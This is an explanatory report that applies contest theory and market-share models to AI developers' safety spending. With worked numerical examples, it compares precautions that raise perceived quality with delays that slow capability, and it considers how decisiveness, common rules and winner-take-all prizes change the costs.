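# Safety Spending That Improves the Product and Safety Spending That Slows Capability in AI Competition

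## What does it mean for safety spending to help or hurt a firm in a contest?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) take precautions, meaning any spending or restraint that aims to reduce the harm a system may do. They train models to behave better, test them for dangerous abilities, block some requests, and occasionally delay a product or decide not to sell it. Some precautions help a company compete because they make the product better in the eyes of paying customers. Others hurt it because they take effort away from making the system more capable, which lets a less careful rival pull ahead. Much of the writing on AI competition treats precautions in general as the second kind.

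Two safety measures may both prevent harm and both use staff time and computing power, but one can win a developer customers while the other can lose it some. For example, a developer might give a chatbot extra training so that it invents fewer facts and more often answers that it does not know. A law firm that once filed a brief with an invented citation has a good reason to buy that chatbot. The same developer might also hold back a finished model for two months while testers find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. During those months, customers who want the newest technology can get it from a competitor, and some of them will stay there.

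Some evidence suggests that honesty training of this kind does little harm to a model's other work. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), researchers trained a language model to abstain from questions it could not answer, then checked whether it had got worse at other tasks, such as summaries and creative writing. Two AI graders scored its helpfulness from 1 to 10. After one version of the training, the score fell from 5.56 to 5.54 with one grader and from 8.62 to 8.61 with the other, OpenAI's GPT-4. However, these scores come from AI graders rather than customers, and they do not show that anyone would pay more for the honest model.

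The damage from the hold depends on how much it is worth to be first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that an early lead can last because customers face switching costs and because the leader can secure hardware, data or talent before these run short. They also acknowledged that followers sometimes do better, because they can build on the leader's research and know more about what the market wants. Whether there is a first-mover advantage (a lasting gain from releasing before rivals) therefore depends on the market. Without one, a firm that holds a release for two months loses roughly two months of extra sales and little after that.

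### The contest rule

Economists would call the developer's situation a contest, because each firm spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of one, and does not get the spending back. According to Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a full description of a contest includes who competes, what they can do, what each action costs, what the prize is, and how actions turn into success. For AI developers, the prize may be a year of customers' spending on AI services, or the commercial lead that goes to whoever first builds a much more powerful system.

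The quantity that decides the contest is the score, written A. In a market, a firm's score is how attractive its product is to customers, taking in what the product can do, how often it fails and whether it is on sale yet. The standard rule for turning scores into results is:

share of firm i = Aᵢʳ / (A₁ʳ + A₂ʳ + … + Aₙʳ)

Here n is the number of firms. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a small lead in score raises a firm's share or its chance of winning.

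"Share" can mean two things in this formula, as Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In a share contest, the firms divide the prize as they divide the sales in a market, so a firm with a 60% share gets 60% of the money. In a winner-take-all race, one firm gets the whole prize, and a 60% share means a 60% chance of winning it. The average payoff is the same in both, so a firm that cares only about its average profit should spend the same amount on either. But in a laboratory comparison of the two, *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) found that people put in more effort for a chance at the whole prize than for a proportional part of it.

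Suppose two firms have scores of 60 and 40. With r = 1, they split the market 60/40, in proportion to their scores. With r = 2, each score is squared, so the comparison is 3,600 to 1,600 and the split becomes about 69/31. The split widens because customers respond more strongly to the same gap in scores.

| Decisiveness r | Firm scoring 60 | Firm scoring 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
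| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

As r grows without limit, the firm with the higher score gets everything, however narrow its lead. But a contest can be winner-take-all at a much lower r. With r = 1 and a single prize, a firm scoring 40 against a rival's 60 still wins four times in ten. How a contest awards its prize is separate from how sharply it responds to scores, and how much a precaution hurts a firm depends on both.

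We can apply the formula to the two opening precautions using invented numbers. Suppose the honesty training raises the leading firm's score from 60 to 63. Its share then rises from 60% to about 61% at r = 1, and from 69% to about 71% at r = 2. Now suppose that during the two-month hold the firm has to keep selling its older model, which scores 50, instead of the new one, which would have scored 60. For those two months its share is about 56% instead of 60% at r = 1, and 61% instead of 69% at r = 2. In this example, higher decisiveness increases both the gain from the training and the loss from the hold.

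The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the rule in 1980, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2001), to study spending that captures a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, without producing anything new. Marketing researchers were already using a similar formula. In *Assumptions for a Market Share Theorem*, Little and Bell (1973) assumed that customers feel some non-negative amount of "attraction" to each seller, that the attractions of several sellers add up, that sellers with equal attraction get equal shares, and that share changes continuously with attraction. They proved that a seller's share must then equal its attraction divided by the total attraction of all sellers. Attraction corresponds to Aʳ in the formula above.

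Their theorem does not specify what attraction consists of. Little and Bell warned that a modeller who squares a quantity that should be cubed will get the shares wrong. The exponent r therefore has to be estimated from data on how customers in a given market respond, because it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

The rule also rests on an assumption that fits AI markets imperfectly. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived it from axioms. The central one is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two firms' shares stays the same when a third firm enters. But a new developer that markets itself as cautious would presumably take more business from an incumbent with the same reputation than from a careless one, and the simple rule cannot represent this. The problem does not arise in a contest between two existing firms.

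### Capability, perceived quality and actual safety

In a market, the score depends on perceived quality, which is how good and reliable customers believe the product to be, because customers pay for what they believe they are getting. Perceived quality is distinct from capability and actual safety. Capability is the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Actual safety is how unlikely the system is to cause harm, including harm to people who never bought it.

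These can change separately. Honesty training may leave a chatbot's capability unchanged, reduce the harm from false answers, and raise perceived quality only after users notice the difference. A confident, polished tone can raise perceived quality immediately without making the product safer. The tests run during the two-month hold don't themselves change the model. They improve actual safety only if the developer acts on the results by retraining the model, adding safeguards or cancelling the release. The model is exactly as capable in May as it was in March, but the score drops because rivals kept releasing products in between.

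Askell and colleagues gave two reasons why the market score can differ from actual safety. The first is that buyers may lack the information to judge safety. A passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and the buyer of a complex AI model is in much the same position. The second is that products can harm people who didn't buy them, which would remain a problem even if buyers knew everything. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, and a car that fails to stop endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. A precaution that protects only outsiders can therefore leave the score unchanged, or lower it, unless buyers care about the outsiders or a court makes the company pay.

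### The sign of a precaution

A quality-raising precaution has the net effect of raising the score customers give the product, while a capability-slowing precaution has the net effect of lowering it, because it delays, weakens or restricts the model. The definitions use the net effect because a single measure can, and often does, raise the score in some ways and lower it in others.

The early instruction-following language models that OpenAI called InstructGPT are a well-documented case. OpenAI trained them on human judgements of their answers as a technique for alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this improved the models' helpfulness to users more than making them a hundred times larger. But Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment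 taxes* that the first version got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that mixing the original kind of training data back in repaired most of the loss. Most of OpenAI's customers still preferred InstructGPT to a model of similar size without this training. The net effect on the score was clearly positive, though it may have been negative for a customer who wanted only translation.

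Whether safety training helps or hurts performance can also depend on the size of the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, reported that similar training made small models worse across a wide variety of tests. After the training, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) did better on tests that gave them no worked examples and as well as before on tests that gave them a few. A developer that had tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it reduces capability.

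The effect of a safety restriction also depends on the customer, since a restriction that reassures a school can irritate an illustrator. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike added that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

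Little and Bell handle this by calculating shares within each customer group and then weighting the groups by their part of total sales. Suppose a developer and its only rival both score 50 with everyone, and r = 1. The developer then makes its chatbot refuse more questions about chemicals and drugs. Hospitals like the change and raise their score for the product to 60. Research laboratories lower theirs to 35 because the chatbot now refuses some of their ordinary questions. The developer's share becomes about 55% among hospitals and 41% among laboratories. If hospitals account for 80% of sales, its overall share rises from 50% to 52%. If they account for half, it falls to 48%. The same precaution is therefore quality-raising in the first market and capability-slowing in the second.

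Honesty training that raises a firm's score may still cost more than the extra sales bring in. To tell whether a precaution is profitable, the firm needs to know its net marginal cost: the direct cost of one more unit of the precaution, minus the market value that unit wins or plus the market value it loses.

### How safety came to look like a pure sacrifice

Models of AI races mostly dropped the possibility that safety spending helps a firm win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model, gives each team a score equal to its capability minus its safety. Other models leave safety out of the score. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is the contest rule with r = 1. Developers buy safety separately, and it lowers the risk of disaster for everyone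 without raising the buyer's chance of winning.

The field's vocabulary developed around the same idea. An *alignment tax* is whatever performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. Wiktionary's entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano said that people might compromise on alignment if it conflicts with competence, but the word "tax" makes it easy to forget that this conflict may not exist.

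Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, later distinguished competitiveness in performance, cost and date. Leike similarly divided the tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. Each affects a firm differently under the contest rule. A performance tax lowers the firm's score. A time-to-deployment tax lowers it for a while, and perhaps permanently if customers do not return. A development tax adds a direct cost without changing the score. The delay can also shrink. Leike reported that the alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but that OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model in three with the data and code already in place.

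Leike also allowed for a negative performance tax, where the safer model performs better. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) went further, arguing that capability has many aspects rather than being a single quantity, and that a developer can constrain some without affecting others. It added that these constraints are often what makes a system worth paying for. The essay's main example is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

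That example is strong for precautions that make a model do what its user wants, but it does not carry over to a two-month hold or to a refusal the user would rather not get. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) is more careful. Its best imaginable case is a technique that removes the gravest risks while improving capability, but researchers would still have to discover it. Once they did, any developer that wanted to keep up would have to adopt it.

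## When firms split a market, what does each kind of precaution cost?

We can use the contest rule to calculate a precaution's net marginal cost. The example below is original to this report and uses invented numbers, so the signs and comparisons matter more than the amounts.

### From a change in score to a change in profit

Suppose one unit of a precaution convinces customers that the product is more reliable, which by itself would raise the firm's score by a proportion q. The same unit also reduces capability, which by itself would lower the score by a proportion d. For small changes, the score rises by about q − d, so a precaution with q = 0.06 and d = 0.01 raises it by about 5%.

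The loss d often comes from diverting computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking chips for extra safety research from customer service capacity with taking them from capability research. The first would immediately slow answers or tighten usage limits, while the second would delay the next model. By the paper's figures, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which under the paper's rule makes capability research the better source. A developer that took chips from there would keep its current score but have a lower score next year than it otherwise would.

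The next step is to turn the change in score into a change in share. If a firm's score rises by 1%, the top line of the contest rule, Aʳ, rises by about r%. The bottom line contains the same Aʳ along with the rivals' scores, so it rises as well, but only by r × share%. The firm's share therefore grows by about r × (1 − share)% of itself. Multiplying by the share turns this into a fraction of the whole market:

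change in share = r × share × (1 − share) × (q − d)

Marketing researchers use the same expression in a different notation. *Understanding Market Shares*, a textbook chapter, defines share elasticity as the percentage change in a brand's share for a 1% change in a variable such as its advertising. In the version of its model that matches the contest rule, this elasticity is b × (1 − share), where b corresponds to r. The product also appears in contest theory. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that in a simple two-player contest, each player's equilibrium spending equals r × p × (1 − p) × the prize, where p is that player's chance of winning.

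Now let V be the value of the market, meaning what a year of its sales is worth to the sellers after the cost of serving customers. Let c be the direct cost of one unit of the precaution, less the accident losses that the firm itself avoids. If a unit takes 1.4 in staff time and computing power and prevents 0.4 in expected refunds and lawsuits, then c = 1. Putting the pieces together:

net marginal cost = c − V × r × share × (1 − share) × (q − d)

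When the result is negative, the precaution pays for itself.

### Two equal firms

Suppose two firms each have half the market, with V = 100, c = 1 and r = 1. Share × (1 − share) is then 0.25, so a 1% rise in score wins a firm 0.25 in sales. The honesty training described earlier might have the values in the left-hand column below if customers notice the improvement. A two-month hold might have the values in the right-hand column if a few buyers like the firm's caution but many more want the newest model.

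| | Quality-raising precaution | Capability-slowing precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in perceived reliability, q | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Loss of capability, d | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Change in score | +5% | −5% |
| Change in market value won | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Cost before market effects, c | 1 | 1 |
| Net marginal cost | −0.25 | 2.25 |

The two precautions cost the same to carry out, but the quality-raising one leaves the firm 0.25 better off, while the capability-slowing one leaves it worse off by more than twice the direct cost. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it is close here. Under the exact contest rule, a 5% higher score raises the firm's market share from 50% to 51.22%, compared with 51.25% in the table.

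With these numbers, the score has to rise by 4% before the extra sales cover the direct cost. If honesty training had q = 0.04 and d = 0.01, it would be quality-raising but still cost the firm 0.25 per unit. If customers did not notice the training, q would be zero and the cost would be 1.25 per unit, because the firm would pay for the training and also lose a little capability.

### The mix

Most developers buy both kinds of precaution. Let m be the mix, the fraction of a firm's safety spending that goes to quality-raising precautions. One unit of mixed spending then costs:

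m × (−0.25) + (1 − m) × 2.25 = 1 + 1.25 × (1 − 2m)

| Mix m | Net cost per unit of safety spending |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 |

With an even mix of the two kinds of precaution, the firm gains as many customers as it loses and pays only the direct cost. When m reaches 0.9, its safety budget has no net cost, because every nine units of quality-raising precautions bring in a total of 2.25, which covers the cost of one capability-slowing unit.

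The threshold depends on V, the amount at stake in the market. If V were 200, each precaution would move sales by 2.5, and the budget would break even at m = 0.7. If V were 80, the budget would break even only if none of the precautions slowed capability. In this example, the threshold stays above one half however large the market becomes, because c is positive and the two market effects are equal in size.

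A firm with m = 0.9 can therefore be as profitable as one that spends nothing on safety, but that gives it no commercial reason to keep the tenth of its safety spending that slows capability. It would earn 0.25 on every unit of that money it moved. The mix measures the burden of a whole safety programme, and a firm that cares only about profit would still judge each precaution separately. It would keep the capability-slowing tenth only if it couldn't split it from the rest, or if a law or a major customer required it.

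### Large and small firms

Share × (1 − share) is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%. With every other number unchanged, the firm's market share determines whether the quality-raising precaution is profitable.

| Firm's share | Share × (1 − share) | Net cost, quality-raising | Net cost, capability-slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.05 | 2.05 |
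| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.05 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

A 5% better score raises sales by only 0.5% for a firm with 90% of the market, because it has few customers left to win. The same improvement raises sales by 4.5% for a firm with 10%, but that firm's sales are small, so both gains equal 0.45% of the whole market. A precaution that raises quality pays for itself only if the firm has between about 28% and 72% of the market. A dominant firm also loses less from a delay, so it can be careful more easily, but it has less commercial reason to be reliable.

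The table uses the same cost per unit of precaution for every firm. That is roughly right for training a model once, since the cost does not depend on how many people later use the model, but it is wrong for a content filter, which checks each request or answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse but need extra computing power. A firm with more users has to run them more often. Suppose the cost c is twice the firm's market share, so that it is still 1 for a firm with half the market. The firm with 10% then pays 0.2 for the filter, gains 0.45 in sales and comes out 0.25 ahead. The firm with 90% pays 1.8 for the same gain in sales and ends up 1.35 behind.

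The formula also works with more than two firms. *Describing Markets and Competition*, from the same textbook, gives an example with four brands holding 30%, 20%, 10% and 40% of a market. With b = 0.5, the first brand gains 1.05 percentage points when it increases one kind of marketing by 10%. Its rivals lose 0.30, 0.15 and 0.60 points, which add up to the first brand's gain. Each rival loses 1.5% of its own sales, so the biggest rival loses the most customers.

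The chapter calls this pattern peculiar. The pattern comes from the same independence assumption that Skaperdas used, which the chapter relaxes by estimating a separate response for each pair of brands. If an AI developer's customers have built their software around its model, the developer would presumably lose fewer of them to a rival's improvement than the simple rule implies.

### When the rival does the same

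The rival does not respond in any of these examples. If it buys the same precaution, both scores rise by 5% or both fall by 5%, so the ratio between them does not change. Each firm keeps half the market and pays 1, whichever precaution they both buy.

The table below shows the profits of two firms, A and B, which each start at 50. The last row adds a capability-slowing precaution with a different cost. It is a delay that costs the firm 1 to carry out but saves it 1.8 in accident losses, so c = −0.8.

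| Precaution | Neither buys (A / B) | Only A buys (A / B) | Both buy (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-raising, c = 1 | 50 / 50 | 50.25 / 48.75 | 49 / 49 |
| Capability-slowing, c = 1 | 50 / 50 | 47.75 / 51.25 | 49 / 49 |
| Capability-slowing, c = −0.8 | 50 / 50 | 49.55 / 51.25 | 50.8 / 50.8 |

In the first row, A gains by buying the precaution whether or not B does. It goes from 50 to 50.25 if B has not bought it, and from 48.75 to 49 if B has. B has the same incentive, so both buy and end up with 49, less than the 50 they started with. In the last row, the delay would leave both firms better off, at 50.8, because the accidents it prevents would hurt them more than the delay does. But A gains 1.25 by selling the newer model while B waits, and B can do the same to A, so neither delays and both stay at 50.

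Gan (2026) calls this kind of gain "business stealing" because the winner takes it from other firms and adds nothing to the total. The paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies racing for commercial leadership.

The two firms' combined profit does not depend on how they divide a fixed market, so they would maximise it by buying every precaution with c below zero and no others. A firm acting alone buys quality-raising precautions with c up to 1.25, because each wins that much business. It buys a capability-slowing precaution only if c is below −1.25, meaning that the precaution saves the firm over 1.25 more in accidents than it costs. Competition therefore leads firms to buy more quality-raising precautions, and fewer capability-slowing ones, than would maximise their combined profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds similar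 over-investment among competing firms that build products on one AI model.

When the two firms spend more on reliability than would maximise their joint profit, their customers benefit from more reliable products. The extra spending is therefore not necessarily too much for everyone else.

Cigarette advertising seems mainly to have moved customers between firms. In 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, although it had stimulated competition between the companies before the ban. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) also concluded that the ban reduced competition. If AI developers agreed to stop competing on reliability, they too could save money and face less pressure from each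 other, but their customers would have worse products.

The results also depend on how quickly the rival copies the precaution. Suppose V is a year of sales that arrive evenly, and customers go back to their old supplier as soon as the rival catches up. The quality-raising precaution wins 1.25 over a full year, so it covers its cost of 1 only if the rival takes at least about ten months to copy it. Faster copying makes this precaution a worse investment but makes a delay less costly. If the rival adopts the same delay after three months, the firm's cost falls from 2.25 to about 1.31.

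A rival has good reason to copy only the precautions that win customers, which weakens the break-even result for the mix. Suppose nine tenths of a firm's safety spending raises quality (m = 0.9) and its rival copies only that part. The firm no longer wins customers with that part but still loses them with the remaining tenth, so its cost per unit rises from zero to about 1.13.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests a firm delaying a release could hope for rivals to imitate its caution, but it should not expect much imitation from a competitor that is already losing. The participants were playing a simplified game, so real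 firms may behave differently.

### A rule that binds both firms

A law or an enforceable agreement can make both firms adopt the same delay. Each then pays 1, compared with 2.25 for a firm that delays alone. The difference of 1.25 is what a firm loses to its rival by delaying alone. The rule removes that loss, but the cost of carrying out the delay stays the same.

At c = 1 both firms would still prefer no rule, because the rule would leave each with 49 instead of 50. At c = −0.8 both would want the rule, but neither would delay without it. A developer that supports regulation but refuses to slow down alone may therefore be sincere.

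The cost of delay depends heavily on how many firms a rule binds. With three equal firms, delay costs a firm about 2.11 if it delays alone. If a rule binds two of the three, delay costs each of them about 1.56, because they no longer lose customers to each other but still lose them to the third. The cost falls to 1 only when the rule binds all three. A national law that does not bind a foreign competitor would therefore remove only part of the extra cost of delaying alone.

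The same logic applies to Gan's model, although its labs compete for a single prize instead of dividing a market. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. A lab acting alone accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule the threshold is 0.0025, because no lab pulls ahead or falls behind. Most of the difference comes from the competition for the prize. But Gan set the strength of that competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the size of the gap is largely an assumption.

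Gan also calculated, in an illustrative scenario, what happens when one lab almost stops capability research and its two rivals are free to respond. The rivals cut their own capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Even though the rivals slow down somewhat, this reduction is only 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs.

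A rule on one kind of spending can also shift competition to another. After the broadcast ban, cigarette companies moved advertising money into print. If all AI developers had to hold their models for two months before release, they might compete harder on price or marketing in the meantime, which would offset some of the saving from the common rule.

### When trust enlarges the market

So far one firm's gain has been the other's loss, because total sales were constant. *Understanding Market Shares* approximates the percentage rise in a firm's sales as the percentage rise in its market share plus the percentage rise in industry sales. If extra marketing raises a brand's share by 6% and industry sales by 1%, the brand sells about 7% more.

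A precaution might enlarge the market if it persuades hospitals or banks that had avoided AI products to start buying them. Let g be the proportion by which one firm's unit of precaution increases total sales. The formula becomes:

net marginal cost = c − V × share × [r × (1 − share) × (q − d) + g]

With g = 0.01, one unit of the quality-raising precaution adds 1 to a market worth 100, and each firm gets half. The buyer's net cost falls from −0.25 to −0.75. If both firms buy, the market grows to about 102 and each firm sells 51. The extra sales now cover the cost, so neither firm is worse off than before.

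When one firm's score rises, its rival loses 1.25 but also receives half of the new sales. Once g exceeds 0.025, the rival gains overall. Each firm ignores this benefit to its rival, so firms go from buying too many quality-raising precautions to buying fewer than would maximise joint profit. This is most likely for precautions against accidents that would frighten customers away from every AI product.

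The market can also shrink. Little and Bell noted that their market-share model can include the option of buying nothing, which customers may choose if they find every current AI model too weak. If each firm's delay reduces total sales by 0.5%, delaying alone costs a firm 2.5. A common rule lowers this cost to 1.5, not 1, because both firms lose some customers who would have bought a better model from one of them.

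### What the sums leave out

These calculations give the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit from a stated starting point, in most cases equal shares. They do not show how much safety each firm would end up buying. The tenth unit of honesty training presumably impresses customers less than the first, so q would fall as the firm spent more. The firm would stop adding units where net marginal cost reached zero, and its rival would be making the same calculation simultaneously.

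Finding where both firms stop requires solving for a full equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its spending. *Strategic Implications of Market Share Attraction Models* (Karnani, 1985) does this for the share rule used here. Fan and colleagues explain that setting net marginal cost to zero is not always enough, because the return on effort can rise before it falls, and a weak competitor may do better by withdrawing. In their contests, players compete on several dimensions and the prize depends on how many they win. With three dimensions, Fan and colleagues can guarantee a single stable outcome for every prize rule and every difference in costs only if r is at most 0.5, below the value used in the examples above.

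Real competitors may not settle at the equilibrium. In laboratory contests, Cason and colleagues found that people typically spent more than the theory predicts, even when they divided the prize. If managers do the same, they will overspend on whatever wins customers by more than these calculations suggest. A higher r would magnify both market effects, and q would be zero if capability alone decided the prize.

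The largest omission is harm to outsiders. The private calculation counts only the accident losses that fall on the firm, and the joint calculation adds up the two firms' profits. Gan's common rule has the same limitation, since it maximises the labs' own gains. Suppose each firm's two-month hold would prevent 5 in expected damage to people who never bought the product. If both firms held, it would cost them 2 in total and spare outsiders 10. Yet each firm would still face a cost of 2.25 for holding alone and 1 under a common rule, because neither figure includes the harm to outsiders.

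## What changes when one firm takes the whole prize?

People who call AI a winner-take-all race may mean any of three things: the prize can't be divided, so one firm gets all of it; a small lead is enough to win; or the prize goes to whoever builds the most capable system, or builds it first, whatever customers think of it. A race can have one of these features without the others, and they affect precautions differently.

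### A prize that nobody can divide

Suppose two equal firms compete for a single contract worth 100 instead of dividing a year's sales. With r = 1, a unit of the quality-raising precaution increases a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 51.25%. That is worth 1.25 on average, the same as the extra sales in a divided market, so the net marginal cost is still −0.25. For the same reason, the capability-slowing precaution still costs 2.25.

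Cason and colleagues built a model that separates an indivisible prize from a decisive contest. Two players compete for 100 francs of experimental money. Each chooses an effort e between 0 and 100 and pays e²/100 francs for it, so every extra point of effort costs more than the last. Each player's performance is their effort multiplied by a random number that represents luck. This number lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in the low-noise version and between 0 and 2 in the high-noise version.

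The 100 francs can then go to the players in three ways. The better performer may take everything, a lottery may pick one winner with chances proportional to performance, or the players may split the money in proportion to performance. The model predicts these efforts and average payoffs in equilibrium:

| | Better performer takes all | Lottery | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, low noise | 70.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
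| Payoff, low noise | 0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Effort, high noise | 50.0 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Payoff, high noise | 25.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

The lottery and the split have the same equilibrium, so an indivisible prize changes nothing by itself for a risk-neutral firm (one that cares only about its average profit). The students who played the game, however, overspent in both.

Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2016), in *Contests with general preferences*, wrote that the two contests are equivalent if and only if the competitors are risk-neutral and the cost of effort is linear. The condition on cost seems stricter than necessary. Cason's players face a rising marginal cost, and the two contests still have the same equilibrium, because the average payoff in each is the same average prize minus the same cost.

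The assumption of risk neutrality matters more when one firm takes the whole prize. A developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might survive on half the market but go bankrupt if it lost a single large prize. In Cason's experiment, risk-averse students put in about 5.7 points less effort than the others in the lottery and 3.2 points less in the split. If managers behave similarly, a cautious firm would compete a little less hard for an indivisible prize. That would weaken both the reward for reliability and the penalty for delay.

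### A small lead that wins

When noise is low, effort in Cason's model roughly doubles, to 70.7, if the better performer takes the whole prize. That effort costs each player 50 francs, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

They spend so much because the contest is more decisive than the lottery. The model's equations imply that, between two equal players at low noise, performing 1% better raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, compared with about a quarter of a point in the lottery. Giving the whole prize to the better performer is therefore about four times as decisive as the lottery, equivalent to r = 4 in the contest rule. With high noise, performing 1% better adds half a point, equivalent to r = 2.

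A research race that depends heavily on luck may be much less decisive than the phrase "winner takes all" suggests. Cason and colleagues cite Baye and Hoppe (2003), who identified conditions under which a patent race is strategically equivalent to a lottery.

A more decisive contest increases the return on anything that raises a firm's score, including reliability. With V = 100, c = 1 and r = 2, a 5% change in score is worth 2.5 to a firm with half the market, compared with 1.25 at r = 1. The quality-raising precaution then has a net cost of −1.5, and the capability-slowing one has a net cost of 3.5. The break-even share of quality-raising precautions falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because the net gain of 10.5 from seven quality-raising units offsets the net cost of three capability-slowing units. At r = 4, the break-even share is 0.6.

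So a developer that spends most of its safety budget on reliability would do better in a more decisive market, at least until its rival copied it, while one that spends mainly on holding back releases would do worse. With an even mix, the cost stays at 1 per unit for any r.

These figures assume that the firms are level. If their scores are instead 60 and 40, the same 5% change is worth 1.2 at r = 1, 2.1 at r = 2 and 2.8 at r = 4, but only 0.8 at r = 10. At r = 10 the leader already has 98% of the market or of the chance of winning, so a small improvement by either firm makes little difference. The capability-slowing precaution would then cost each firm about 1.8, compared with 13.5 if they were level, so a very decisive contest discourages caution most when the firms are close.

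A firm that is hopelessly behind might ease off. Cason and colleagues describe experimental evidence of a "discouragement effect", in which weaker players put in less effort against a much stronger opponent. But the players who took more risks when behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* could still hope to catch up, because unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps per round and safe development only 1. A trailing AI developer is also tempted to take more risks, unless the gap is too large to close.

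A competition can also be decisive because of how the results of several smaller contests are combined. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) models two contestants who fight several identical battles for a prize that depends on how many each wins. They may split the prize in proportion to their wins, or whoever wins the majority may take all of it.

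Suppose two developers compete separately for coding tools, office software and customer service, each with a 50% chance of winning each market. A precaution then raises one firm's chance in each market to 51.25%. If the prize is divided in proportion to the markets won, that firm's average share rises by 1.25 percentage points. If the firm that wins at least two markets becomes the standard supplier and takes everything, its chance of the whole prize rises by about 1.9 points. The majority rule multiplies the effect of a small change in the firm's chances by about 1.5, whether the change is a gain from reliability or a loss from delay.

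### A prize for capability alone

Suppose that customers no longer decide who wins. For example, the first developer to build a system that can do most AI research by itself might gain a lasting lead. Perceived reliability, q, then drops out of the calculation, and only the loss of capability, d, remains.

Without q, honesty training lowers the score by 1% instead of raising it by 5%. At r = 1, this adds 0.25 to the direct cost of 1, for a total of 1.25. The two-month hold loses its small gain from cautious customers and costs 2.5. At r = 2, honesty training costs 1.5 and the hold costs 4.

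| What decides the prize | Decisiveness r | Net cost, quality-raising | Net cost, capability-slowing | Break-even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | −0.25 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| Customers | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Capability alone | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | None |
| Capability alone | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | None |

Every mix has a cost in the last two rows. Even a firm that spent its whole safety budget on honesty training would pay 1.25 or 1.5 per unit. The training is still "quality-raising" because customers would like it, but their opinion no longer affects the result.

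For the two-month hold, doubling decisiveness raises the loss from 2.25 to 3.5. A capability prize, which takes the decision away from customers, raises it only to 2.5, because few customers valued the hold anyway. Greater decisiveness makes honesty training more profitable, but a capability prize turns a gain of 0.25 into a loss of 1.25.

The change from customers to capability as what decides the prize harms a safety budget as a whole more than the doubling of r does if quality-raising precautions make up more than about 27% of the spending. It also removes any commercial reason to buy the precautions that competition had been encouraging. Once capability alone decides the prize, the more decisive the contest is, the more a firm loses by taking any precaution that reduces its capability.

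Gan's model gives an indication of how strongly decisiveness can matter when speed decides the prize. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes compared with its rivals, and customer revenue is not part of its payoff. In the baseline, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Changing that decisiveness changes how hard the three labs race:

| Decisiveness in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
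|---|---|---|
| None (arrival dates do not affect the prize) | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 81% |

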